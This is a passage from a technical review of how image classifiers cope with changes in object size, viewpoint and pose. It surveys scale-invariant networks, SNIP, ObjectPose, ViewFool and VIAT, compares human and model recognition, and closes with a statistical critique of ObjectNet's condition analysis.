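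The scale-channel network in the last column of the table is designed to be nearly scale-invariant. The software makes 17 copies of each image, resized in steps of about 19%, and crops or pads them to the same dimensions. A small convolutional network computes class scores for each copy with the same filters, and the final scores are the averages over the copies.

Neighboring copies differ in size by 19%, so copies four steps apart differ by a factor of two. If a digit doubles in size, the view that one copy provided now comes from the copy four steps away. The average over the copies does not depend on their order, so it changes only slightly, as some views drop out at the ends of the range and new ones enter. This network was trained only on digits of size 1, but it scored at least 98.6% on digits from half to four times that size. Its accuracy fell at size 8, where parts of the digits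 lie outside the image.

Resized copies are not enough without the averaging. Jansson and Lindeberg also tried replacing the averaging with a final layer that learned how to combine the scores from the different copies. After training at one size, this version scored an average of 59.0% on test sizes 1 to 4, compared with 61.7% for the ordinary network and 99.3% for the averaging version. When all the training digits are the same size, the weights for copies that matter only at other sizes barely affect the training error, so they can take arbitrary values. Training on sizes 1 to 4 raised the learned-layer version's score to 99.3%.

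The averaging version processes only the centre of each enlarged copy, so it depends on the object being there. Another version searched every whole copy and took the highest score, which lowered the average to 97.6%. Jansson and Lindeberg suspect that an enlarged part of one digit sometimes produces a high score for a different digit.

A related design resizes the filters instead of the image. In *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020), every filter is a weighted sum of derivatives of a Gaussian, the two-dimensional bell curve g with width σ:

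filter = C₁ σ ∂g/∂x + C₂ σ ∂g/∂y + ½ (C₃ σ² ∂²g/∂x² + 2 C₄ σ² ∂²g/∂x∂y + C₅ σ² ∂²g/∂y²)

Training sets the weights C₁ to C₅. Several copies of the network run in parallel with these weights but different values of σ, so each copy has the same filters at a different width. The powers of σ keep the filters' responses equally strong across widths. As before, the final score is the average or maximum of the copies' scores.

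In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) tested this design on more complicated images, using Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained at the original size and tested at sizes from half to double. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was about 93% at the training size, almost the same at double size and 4 to 7 points lower at half size. On CIFAR-10, it was 85–86% at the training size, 7 to 9 points lower at double size and 8 to 10 points lower at half size. A network with the same kind of filters at only one width did about as well at the training size, but its accuracy fell steeply at smaller and larger sizes.

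Networks can be made scale covariant without losing much accuracy on ordinary tests. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2026) extended the design from 6 layers to 18. A version with one filter width per layer scored 89.4% on STL-10, a set of 96-pixel photographs taken from ImageNet. Three established networks, each with about five times as many parameters, scored between 88.5% and 91.5%. STL-10 is small and has only ten classes, so these results do not show how well the design would work on the whole of ImageNet.

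Developers gain little from such a network if they know the range of sizes in advance and have plenty of images. On digits of sizes 1 to 4, an ordinary network averaged 99.1% accuracy and the averaging network 99.4% when both were trained on the whole range. The design is more useful for sizes outside the training range and when there are few training images. When Jansson and Lindeberg reduced the number of training digits but kept the sizes varied, the averaging network's accuracy held up best.

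### Recognising small images in ImageNet

Singh and Davis (2017), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, studied small objects in photographs. In their first experiment, they shrank ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels. Enlarging these to 224 pixels returns the objects to their usual apparent size but leaves them blurred. Singh and Davis then compared three versions of ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network:

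- They trained the first on sharp 224-pixel photographs and tested it on the enlarged ones. The smaller the intermediate image, the lower its accuracy.
- They trained the second directly on small images, of 48 or 96 pixels. They also changed its first layers, which normally reduce the width of the map to a quarter and could erase much of a small object. On images of the same small size, it was much more accurate than the first network.
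- They took the first network and fine-tuned it on the blurred, enlarged images. This was the most accurate of the three.

Enlarging a 48-pixel image adds no information, so all three networks had the same information about each test picture. The first network's lower accuracy must therefore come from how it was trained and built rather than from the lost detail. The objects were as large as in its training images, so the mismatch was in sharpness rather than apparent size.

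Because the third network outperformed the second, Singh and Davis conclude that filters learned from sharp images also help with blurred ones. If so, it was better to train on varied images first and then on images that match the test images than to train on matching images throughout. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the third network also had more training in total and kept the original first layers.

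### Training a detector on matching object sizes

Their second experiment was on object detection, where a model must find every object in an image, draw a box around it and name it. Object size is a greater problem here than in classification. By Singh and Davis's measure of relative size, the median object in ImageNet is 0.554 times as wide as the image. In COCO, a standard detection dataset with 80 classes, the figure is 0.106, so a typical object covers about 1% of the image. The largest tenth of COCO objects are almost 20 times the size of the smallest tenth.

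COCO photographs are typically 480 × 640 pixels. Singh and Davis enlarged the test images to about 1,400 × 2,000, which makes an object 32 pixels wide appear about 93 pixels wide. They trained the same detector in five ways and measured how well it found small objects, those under 32 × 32 pixels in the original photograph. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

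| Height of training images (pixels) | Objects used in training | Score on small objects |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | All | 19.6 |
| 1,400 | All | 19.9 |
| 1,400 | Only those up to 80 pixels in the original | 16.4 |
| 480, 800 and 1,400 | All | 19.5 |
| 480, 800 and 1,400 | Only those of suitable size at each resolution | 21.4 |

Training at the test resolution instead of at 800 pixels made small objects the same size as in the test, but raised the score by only 0.3. Singh and Davis attribute the limited gain to the larger objects. At this resolution, a 300-pixel object becomes about 875 pixels wide, which is too large for the network to classify well, and training on such objects worsens the detector.

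Leaving the larger objects out of training lowered the detector's score by 3.5 points, even though the remaining objects matched the test sizes much better. The detector had lost about 30% of its training examples, along with the poses and appearances they contained. A large, clear picture of a dog apparently helps a detector learn to find small dogs. The experiment does not separate the effect of less variety from the effect of fewer examples, which would require a comparison with a detector trained after removing 30% of the objects at random.

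Training at several resolutions did not help either. It showed the detector each object at several sizes, but some of these were extremely small or large.

The last method, which Singh and Davis named SNIP (Scale Normalization for Image Pyramids), uses the same three resolutions but trains the detector on a different range of object sizes at each. At 1,400 pixels the detector learns only from objects up to 80 pixels across in the original photograph, at 800 pixels from those between 40 and 160, and at 480 pixels from those above 120. In a typical photograph, a 60-pixel object then appears 175 pixels wide at the highest resolution, and a 150-pixel object appears 250 pixels wide at the middle one. Both are close to 224 pixels, the size of the ImageNet pictures on which the network was first trained.

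SNIP can restrict the object sizes used in training without discarding any objects, because each one falls within the accepted range at one or more resolutions. At the other resolutions, the software ignores the object and candidate boxes that overlap it, so the detector is not penalised for finding it. In testing, the detector processes all three versions of a picture, keeps only detections of suitable size from each and merges them.

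SNIP and ordinary training at several resolutions used the same photographs, so the 1.9-point difference between them is the clearest measure of the benefit of consistent sizes. SNIP also helped with large objects, raising the score on them from 48.5 to 50.1, and the overall score from 35.9 to 37.8, compared with a detector trained at one resolution and tested at three. Consistent sizes helped in this experiment as long as the detector could still learn from every object, but reduced accuracy when they required excluding 30% of the objects from training.

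This seems to conflict with the digit experiments, in which training on a wide range of sizes did almost no harm. But COCO has a much wider range of sizes, and its objects are harder to recognise. The detector also started from a network trained on ImageNet, whose filters already suited objects of a certain size.

Small departures from the ideal size are probably harmless. *SNIPER* (2018) tripled the speed of training at several resolutions by using small crops from the resized photographs instead of whole images. *AutoFocus* (2018) notes that these crops change the size of many objects by cutting through them, but that this did not lower the detector's performance.

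### Size mismatch and lost detail

A small object covers fewer pixels than objects in the training images usually do, and those pixels contain less information. Training or resizing can correct the first problem but not the second. Suppose software shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs. The stripes 0 1 0 1 become ½ ½, and so does a plain grey area, ½ ½ ½ ½. If two shirts differ only in that one has these stripes and the other is plain grey, their shrunken images are identical, and any classifier will give both the same answer.

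Enlarging the picture again does not restore the stripes, but it can help the network use the detail that remains. The last feature map of a typical convolutional network has one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, so a 32-pixel object fills a single position. Enlarged to 93 pixels, the object covers about nine.

To estimate how much lost accuracy could be recovered by training at the test size, we can test networks trained at different sizes on the same small images. In experiments by Touvron and colleagues, a network trained at 224 pixels was about 48 points less accurate on 64-pixel images than on 224-pixel images. Training at 64 pixels recovered about 34 of those points, and the remaining 14 include any loss from missing detail.

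How much of the loss comes from mismatch depends on what the objects look like. Digits remain legible at half size, and the scale-channel network lost only 0.8 points on them while the ordinary network lost 37, so almost all of the ordinary network's loss was due to mismatch. On photographs, even scale-covariant networks lose several points at half size, which Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute mainly to lost information and the difficulty of representing very narrow filters on a pixel grid.

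Results from their deeper 2026 networks provide some support for this explanation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by about 7 points at the training size, by up to 12 points on enlarged images and by up to 8.5 points on shrunken ones. The deeper networks removed much of the extra loss on enlarged images, which still contain all the original detail within the frame, but hardly changed the extra loss on shrunken images.

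The results on STL-10 show the same pattern. With two of the three ways of combining the copies' scores, the deeper networks were as accurate at double size as at the training size. At half size, the largest drops in accuracy were 9 to 11.5 points. Some of the drop may be an artefact, since Perzanowski and Lindeberg filled the space around the shrunken photographs with mirror images of their edges.

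When an object shows too little detail, moving the camera closer or using a higher-resolution camera puts more pixels on it. If the original photograph has more pixels than the network normally receives, processing it at a higher resolution may be enough. A single method may not work across a very wide range of object sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that the same processing can work for objects whose sizes differ by a factor of 100 or more, because an object a few pixels wide looks so different from one that fills the frame.

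## Unusual viewpoints and poses

If a photographer steps closer to a mug or tilts the camera sideways, the new picture is roughly an enlarged or rotated copy of the old one, and software can undo the change. If the photographer walks around the mug, the handle may disappear behind the body, and a side missing from the first picture comes into view. Turning the mug has the same effect, except on the lighting and background, so researchers usually study viewpoint and pose together.

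Take a point on an object that lies a distance X to the right of the object's centre and Z behind it, and let D be the distance from the camera to the centre. The point appears in the picture at x = fX/(D + Z), where f depends on the lens. After the object turns by an angle θ about its vertical axis, the same point appears at

x′ = f (X cos θ + Z sin θ) / (D + Z cos θ − X sin θ).

To calculate x′, software needs the depth Z, which a flat picture does not record. Resizing or rotating the picture requires only the positions already in it. Even with the right depths, software would have no pixels for surfaces hidden in the original picture.

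After an object makes a moderate turn, surfaces that were hidden can make up most of its picture. Seen from far away and straight ahead, a school bus 2.5 metres wide and 10 metres long shows only its front. When it turns by θ, the front spans 2.5 cos θ metres of the view and the side spans 10 sin θ metres. At 30 degrees these are about 2.2 and 5 metres, so the side takes up about 70% of the bus's width in the picture.

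Editing the test image therefore cannot restore a familiar view, except by guessing what the object looks like from that angle. Distorting the training photographs cannot produce the missing views either, because two-dimensional transformations do not simulate a change of viewpoint (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*). Developers need photographs from other angles or 3D models, which are digital descriptions of an object's surface that software can render from any direction.

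### The first tests with rendered objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D models to test how well networks trained on ImageNet recognise familiar objects in random poses. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 most realistic, all of which showed objects found in traffic, such as fire engines and traffic lights. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, recognised 83.2% of ordinary views of these objects, so the rendering itself did not greatly impair recognition. When the software placed the objects at random positions and angles, median accuracy fell to 3.09%.

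That figure overstates the effect of viewpoint, because the random placement also varied the distance, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. A second experiment isolated rotation better. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses that the network had recognised, then changed one angle at a time to 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 10 degrees for a turn about the vertical axis, 8 degrees for a forward or backward tilt, and 9 degrees for a sideways tilt. Ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side, caused far fewer errors.

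Alcorn and colleagues suggested two explanations. ImageNet may contain too few unusual poses, or networks may be fragile even close to the poses they have learned. More varied training images should solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

Training AlexNet, an older network, on misclassified poses of the 30 objects reduced its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. With so few examples of each class, the network had probably learned what these particular objects looked like from all sides, rather than what fire engines, for example, look like in general.

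### ObjectPose

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny (2023) ran a broader test on 38 networks. Their dataset, ObjectPose, contains 27,540 images of 17 rendered objects, including a tank, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They rotated each object about one of three axes at a time and showed it against two photographs of its usual surroundings and a plain grey background. They used images within 10 degrees of upright for comparison.

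Every network was less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaging 29.5. Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by about 90 degrees. This is probably because the bus in the example above shows none of its original front at 90 degrees, whereas at 180 degrees its outline is a mirror image of the original.

Some errors were understandable. In their 2022 preprint, Abbas and Deny report that the best network mistook a hammerhead for another kind of shark when its head was out of sight. But the network also mistook a cannon for a harp and a bicycle for a unicycle.

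For most networks, rotation within the picture plane was almost as harmful as rotation out of it, even though in-plane rotation hides no part of the object. But ordinary training can deal with in-plane rotation. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, was trained on randomly rotated and sheared images. It performed very well when the whole test image was rotated, but less well when the object turned in depth.

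Networks trained on more images generally lost less accuracy. Those trained only on ImageNet scored low, those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k did better, and the best were trained on 300 million images or more. However, the networks also differed in other ways. A smaller version of Noisy Student, trained on the same 300 million images, did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat the largest Noisy Student, perhaps because its training included no rotated images.

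The choice of objects probably enlarged the measured drop. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised with more than 90% accuracy when they were upright. This sensibly excludes objects that networks fail to recognise just because the rendering is poor. But an object may pass partly because its upright view happens to suit the network, and that advantage can disappear when the object is rotated. To use invented figures, suppose that all the available objects average 80% accuracy upright and 55% rotated, a drop of 25 points. If those that pass average 96% upright and 62% rotated, the measured drop is 34 points. The selection used only ResNet-50, so the effect on the other networks depends on how similar their errors are to ResNet-50's.

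### Combined changes of pose and size

An object in an unusual pose is often also unusually small or large. Abbas and Deny tested this combination on grey backgrounds and compared the results with a simple rule:

accuracy when rotated and rescaled = accuracy when rotated × accuracy when rescaled.

If rotation and rescaling cause errors independently, a network that scores 80% on rotated objects and 70% on rescaled ones should score 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% on objects that are both rotated and rescaled. This rule predicted the accuracy of most of the networks well. Turning the objects about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning them about one. With rescaling added, the total drop from the usual poses was 24.5 to 78.2 points, and the best network scored 75%.

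The simple product is accurate only if the network recognises nearly all the objects in their usual pose and size. If it recognises only a share b of them, the product counts its errors on the rest twice, because they lower both factors. Dividing the product by b corrects this, which for b = 0.9 raises the prediction from 56% to 62%. Selecting objects that were easy to recognise upright kept b close to 1. The product would also be too low if the same objects were hard to recognise in both conditions.

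If the rule holds for further changes, a network that is 90% accurate under each of five changes would be only 59% accurate when all five occur together. Testing one condition at a time could therefore greatly overstate accuracy in places where all the conditions vary.

### Real objects filmed from several sides

Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on photographs of real objects. They took about 10,000 images in ten classes from CO3D, a collection of videos made by workers who walked around everyday objects. For comparison, they used the same classes in ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in much the same way as ImageNet's. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower on CO3D, but four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

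The drop is much smaller than the 29.5 points on ObjectPose, and Abbas and Deny suggest that the workers did not film all the unusual views that software can render. Someone who walks around a chair sees its back and sides but rarely its underside, and the chair stays upright. In the accounting identity, the share p_test(z) of extreme views is therefore large for ObjectPose and small for CO3D. The 5.2-point drop also does not isolate the effect of viewpoint, because the two sets show different objects in different surroundings. Such differences can matter more than viewpoint, as the networks lost 10.4 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which both contain mostly ordinary views.

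Changing the architecture does not seem to solve the problem. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) tested networks on photographs with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings and weather. Transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks on ordinary images, but both lost about the same amount of accuracy on the unusual ones.

### Errors within the training range

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks trained on every view are reliable from every view. They used about half a million rendered images of objects from 11 classes. For both training and test images, the software drew the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view from the same uniform distributions, and it sampled the lights in the same way. Every class appeared from all directions, so the networks did not have to recognize a class from a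 viewpoint they had seen only for other classes.

The test conditions therefore matched the training conditions as closely as possible. Even so, ResNet18, a small convolutional network, recognised only 75% of new images of the objects it had trained on, and a vision transformer recognised 58%. Madan and colleagues then took images that a network had classified correctly and searched for a nearby camera position, still within the training range, that would cause an error. The search succeeded for 71% of the images with ResNet18, and the camera parameters changed by an average of only 1.83% of their range. With the transformer, it succeeded for 85%, with an average change of 1.34%.

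These results support Alcorn and colleagues' second explanation, that networks can be fragile near poses they have learned, but the results are less surprising given the ordinary test scores. ResNet18 was wrong on a quarter of random images, and its errors were scattered over the whole range of camera positions, so many correctly classified images were bound to have an error close by. The objects were also unusually hard to recognise because the software had replaced their colours and textures with a single plain material.

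In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two groups of points drawn from separate ranges. The networks were more than 99% accurate, but the search still found errors near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Increasing the number of coordinates from 20 to 100 raised the number of training examples needed almost a hundredfold. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 points did not help.

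So including a viewpoint in the training data does not guarantee that a network will answer correctly from that viewpoint. Wider coverage may still raise average accuracy a great deal, but Madan and colleagues did not compare their networks with others trained on fewer views. Average accuracy may be what matters for a photo search engine, but scattered errors are a more serious concern for a vehicle that must recognise a particular truck from a particular angle.

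### How well people recognise the same objects

An unusual view, like low resolution, can hide the features that identify an object, so it helps to test whether people can still recognise it. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people and a range of models rendered objects from 51 ImageNet classes. The people and models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

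| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people took about two seconds on average and recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, so the pictures contained enough information to choose the right name. When a flickering pattern replaced the picture after 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell almost to the classifiers' level. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs the extra time to gather more evidence or pass signals back and forth between its visual areas. The classifiers they tested process every image in a single pass with a fixed number of steps.

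The choice of images put the classifiers at a disadvantage. The large Noisy Student network had misclassified about half of the rotated pictures, and for these the wrong option was the network's incorrect label. The five classifiers, which did not include Noisy Student, averaged 54.2% on these pictures and 80.0% on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues reported that Noisy Student failed on 14.5% of random poses. If we weight the two groups to match that rate, the classifiers' average rises from 67.1% to about 76%, still far below that of people with unlimited time.

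People with only 40 milliseconds made different mistakes from the classifiers. To compare them, Ollikka and colleagues measured how often two observers were both right or both wrong, then corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the pictures (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Measured against this chance level, the classifiers' errors resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. All the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people saw from its overall shape that it could not be one. People who had only glimpsed a jellyfish often mistook it for a lampshade, but the classifiers did not.

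The vision-language models in the study, which date from 2024 or earlier, varied widely in accuracy on rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to people with unlimited time, while GPT-4o scored 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. A model could score below chance, as Claude 3 Opus did, because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini processed the images differently or had trained on more suitable ones. Its score shows that not all large models of that period were weak on unusual poses.

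### Recent models and the distance from a reference view

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the internal features of more recent models match across viewpoints, without training the models further. The researchers used real videos of objects in 15 classes, with views up to 90 degrees away from the first frame. They stored features from a few reference views with the correct label for each part of the image. To label each part of a new view, they compared its features with the 30 most similar stored ones.

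The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. With reference views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, DINOv3 scored 0.809 on the angles in between. With a single reference view at 0 degrees, it scored 0.773 on angles from 15 to 90 degrees. SigLIP 2 scored 0.564 on the first test and 0.481 on the second, and TIPS, another model trained on images and text, scored 0.667 and 0.462. For all seven models, the score fell fastest over the first small changes of angle and then levelled off.

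This test measures how well models outline objects, so its scores do not translate directly into classification accuracy. SigLIP 2 scored low even with four reference views, which suggests that its features are poorly suited to the task for reasons other than viewpoint. Comparing each model with itself is more informative, and by that measure DINOv3 was the most stable.

Features can be stable across viewpoints without being invariant to them. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) compared each picture of an object with 162 rendered views of the same object and ranked the views by how similar their features were. Features that were the same from every viewpoint would give no useful ranking. The features of 31 versions of pretrained models contained information about pose, but the amount varied and had no steady relation to model size. On real photographs, the smallest DINOv3, with 21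 million parameters, ranked the views better than the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion. Pose information is useful to a robot that has to grasp an object, but a classifier built on such features still has to learn to ignore differences in pose.

### Training on the most difficult views

Random views are an inefficient way to find a network's weaknesses if the worst ones are rare. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, developed a method to search for them. They first fitted a neural radiance field to about 100 pictures of each object. This is a small network that learns the colour and density at every point in space and can then render the object from new angles. The search then adjusts a probability distribution p(v) over camera positions and angles v to maximise

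E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ H(p(v)).

R(v) is the rendered picture, f the classifier, y the correct class and L the classifier's error, averaged over the distribution. H measures how spread out the distribution is, and λ sets the weight of H. Without the H term, the search could settle on a single view that the classifier gets wrong only because of a flaw in the rendering, or that a photographer could never reproduce exactly.

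Dong and colleagues searched for viewpoints from which image classifiers make mistakes. On 100 objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random views and 89% of those found by the search. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored between 70% and 80% on natural views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 pictures from the difficult viewpoints. Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects from near the viewpoints found by the search. ResNet-50 was wrong in at least 81% of the frames for each of seven objects, but it always recognised the eighth, an orange.

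In a later project, Ruan and colleagues added such views to the training images. Their method, VIAT (Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training), alternates between finding difficult views and training the network on them. It searches for several clusters of difficult views per object, so that the network does not adapt to just one. The researchers used 1,000 rendered objects from 100 ImageNet classes and kept a tenth for testing. The table compares VIAT with adding ordinary or random views of the same training objects.

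| Rendered views added to training | ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, difficult views | Vision transformer, ImageNet photographs | Vision transformer, difficult views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Difficult (VIAT) | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Training on random views helped more than training on ordinary ones, and training on difficult views helped most, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Unlike AlexNet in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, these networks also improved on new objects, probably in part because they had trained on nine objects per class. But the test views came from the same kind of search as VIAT's training views, so the training views were similar to the test views as well as diverse.

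The benefit was much smaller on pictures from other sources. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D and from 35.9% to 37.4% on the ObjectNet test set. Random views added no more than 0.2 points on either dataset. Among existing multi-view collections, accuracy rose most on MIRO, a set of 120 objects photographed from all around, from 57.4% to 65.9%.

VIAT also requires a lot of computation. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Omniview-Tuning* that training ResNet-50 this way on only 1,000 objects takes around 400 hours on a graphics processor. They designed a less computationally demanding method for CLIP models, which learn to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. They assembled 4.6 million pictures of almost 100,000 objects, some rendered and some from videos, and had another model write the captions. The captioning model also misnamed objects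 seen from odd angles, so they gave it the correct class with each picture.

Fine-tuning then trained the model to match images with captions, as usual, and also to represent different views of the same object more similarly. For each object, the training averaged the representations of all its views and moved the five furthest from that average closer to it. Changing only these outliers was meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. For the same reason, the training updated only a small share of the parameters and included ImageNet photographs.

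Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on four viewpoint benchmarks by 9.6, 10.2 and 8.9 points for three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The smallest model gained 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+, a larger set of difficult rendered views, but 5.9 on photographs with unusual poses. ImageNet-V+ also appears to show the same 1,000 rendered objects that VIAT used, which were among the sources of the fine-tuning images, so part of the larger gain may come from fine-tuning on the same objects. The largest version of MetaCLIP, which started with higher accuracy, gained only 1.8 points on average and lost 1.9 points on the photographs.

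Ruan and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of no more than 2.6 points on other kinds of distribution shift, but some individual losses were larger. After fine-tuning on many views of rendered and filmed objects, the smallest OpenCLIP model lost 7.8 points on sketches, 10.7 on artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and 10.8 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs. It gained 1.3 points on ImageNet. The fine-tuning had made the model more accurate under changes in viewpoint but less accurate under other conditions that the new images did not represent.

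The improvement carried over only partly to LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to process images and then describes them in words. When the fine-tuned CLIP replaced the original, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA named the right object in 26.4% of its descriptions of ImageNet-V+ pictures, up from 20.4%. On real photographs of objects in unusual poses, the figure rose only from 46.4% to 46.5%.

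## ObjectNet: a test set with random viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds

The real objects in CO3D nearly always stand upright, and the objects in ObjectPose are rendered. To test classifiers on real photographs of objects in unusual positions, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked thousands of people to pose household objects according to random instructions. The resulting test set, *ObjectNet*, has 313 classes and 50,000 photographs, as many as ImageNet's validation set.

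### How people took the photographs

Workers on Mechanical Turk took the pictures at home with their phones. Few people own all 313 kinds of object, so the software let each worker choose from ten at a time. It then picked one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera positions (above the object, to its side, or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.

The phone showed the worker a plain box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, because a sample picture might have influenced which chair or teapot the worker chose. The box turned into the required position and stayed on the screen while the worker lined up the object with it. Workers could get to within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation.

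In web photos, plates usually appear on tables, so a network can learn to use the table as a clue that an object is a plate. The random instructions make such clues less useful, because workers had to photograph plates in bedrooms as often as in kitchens.

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs and discarded almost half. Many workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object (23%), and others shared premises, so the same backgrounds kept recurring (20%). The people who checked the photographs rejected only clear mistakes, to avoid removing objects just because they were hard to recognise. ImageNet's checks probably did remove such objects if, as Shirali and Hardt argue, workers tend to accept stereotypical pictures.

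ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the photographs. Each photograph has a one-pixel red border, which helps developers recognise ObjectNet pictures in other datasets. Users remove the border before testing.

The instructions did not cover lighting, clutter or the distance to the camera, and all the objects had to be safe and easy to move. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, pointed out that the set lacks controlled variation in clutter and in how much of the object is hidden. The reviewer added that the rotations introduce their own bias, since workers sometimes had to hold an object in an unnatural position.

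### The loss of accuracy compared with ImageNet

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share. All six were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet photographs than on ImageNet ones. The newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap hardly changed.

Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, recognised the object in 29% of the photographs overall. It recognised 60–80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

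The random instructions probably don't explain all of the loss, since Abbas and Deny's networks lost about 10 points even on ImageNetV2. ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more ways than ImageNetV2 does, including the cameras, the lighting and the particular objects people had at home.

### Accuracy by room, rotation and viewpoint

To find the cause of the drop in accuracy, Barbu and colleagues grouped ResNet-152's answers by condition. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They also report that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level when they keep only the better-performing conditions. Another NeurIPS reviewer praised this result for ruling out other main causes, such as lighting.

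However, Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions by measured accuracy separately within each class, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. The best room might be the kitchen for mugs and the bedroom for hammers. Even if the room made no difference, one of the four would score highest by chance in each class, so the averages would still show a gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked rooms.

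An illustrative calculation shows how large this gap could be. Suppose the room has no effect and the network has a 30% chance of recognising each photograph, independently of the others. Suppose also that each class has 160 photographs, 40 from each room. The standard deviation of the accuracy measured in one room is then

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

The highest and lowest of four independent, normally distributed values differ on average by 2.06 standard deviations, so the expected gap is

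2.06 × 7.2 ≈ 15 points.

This is as large as the reported gap for background. For viewpoint, which has three groups of about 53 photographs each, the same calculation gives 11 points, compared with the reported gap of 15.

More realistic assumptions would not remove the problem. If the network recognised 10% of the photographs in half of the classes and 50% in the other half, the expected gap between rooms would still be about 13 points. Uneven numbers of photographs per room would widen the gap, as would several similar photographs by the same worker.

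Real differences between rooms would also have widened the gap. If true accuracy varied between rooms with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, as large as the chance variation, the expected gap would be about 21 points. The reported gap of 15 points is therefore little evidence that the room matters much on average.

Barbu and colleagues report a 20-point gap between the best and worst rotation, but chance alone would produce a much larger gap if each of the 50 rotations were scored separately. Each class has only about three photographs per rotation. Even if rotation had no effect, a network with 30% accuracy would get all three right for at least one rotation in about three-quarters of the classes, and all three wrong for about 17 rotations per class. The average gap between the best and worst rotation would be around 90 points. Barbu and colleagues therefore presumably combined rotations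 into larger groups, and the share of the 20 points due to chance depends on the size of those groups.

The claim that good conditions restore accuracy has the same weakness. The four rooms and three viewpoints form 12 combinations, each with about 13 photographs per class. If we picked the best combination for every class, accuracy would rise from 30% to about 50% by luck alone. With rotations included, there are 600 combinations for 160 photographs, and nearly nine in ten of the combinations that occur contain a single photograph. We could then reach 100% by picking, for each class, a combination whose only photograph the network happened to get right. Barbu and colleagues do not say how many conditions they kept, so we cannot calculate how much of the recovery was luck, but the recovery does not rule out lighting or other causes.

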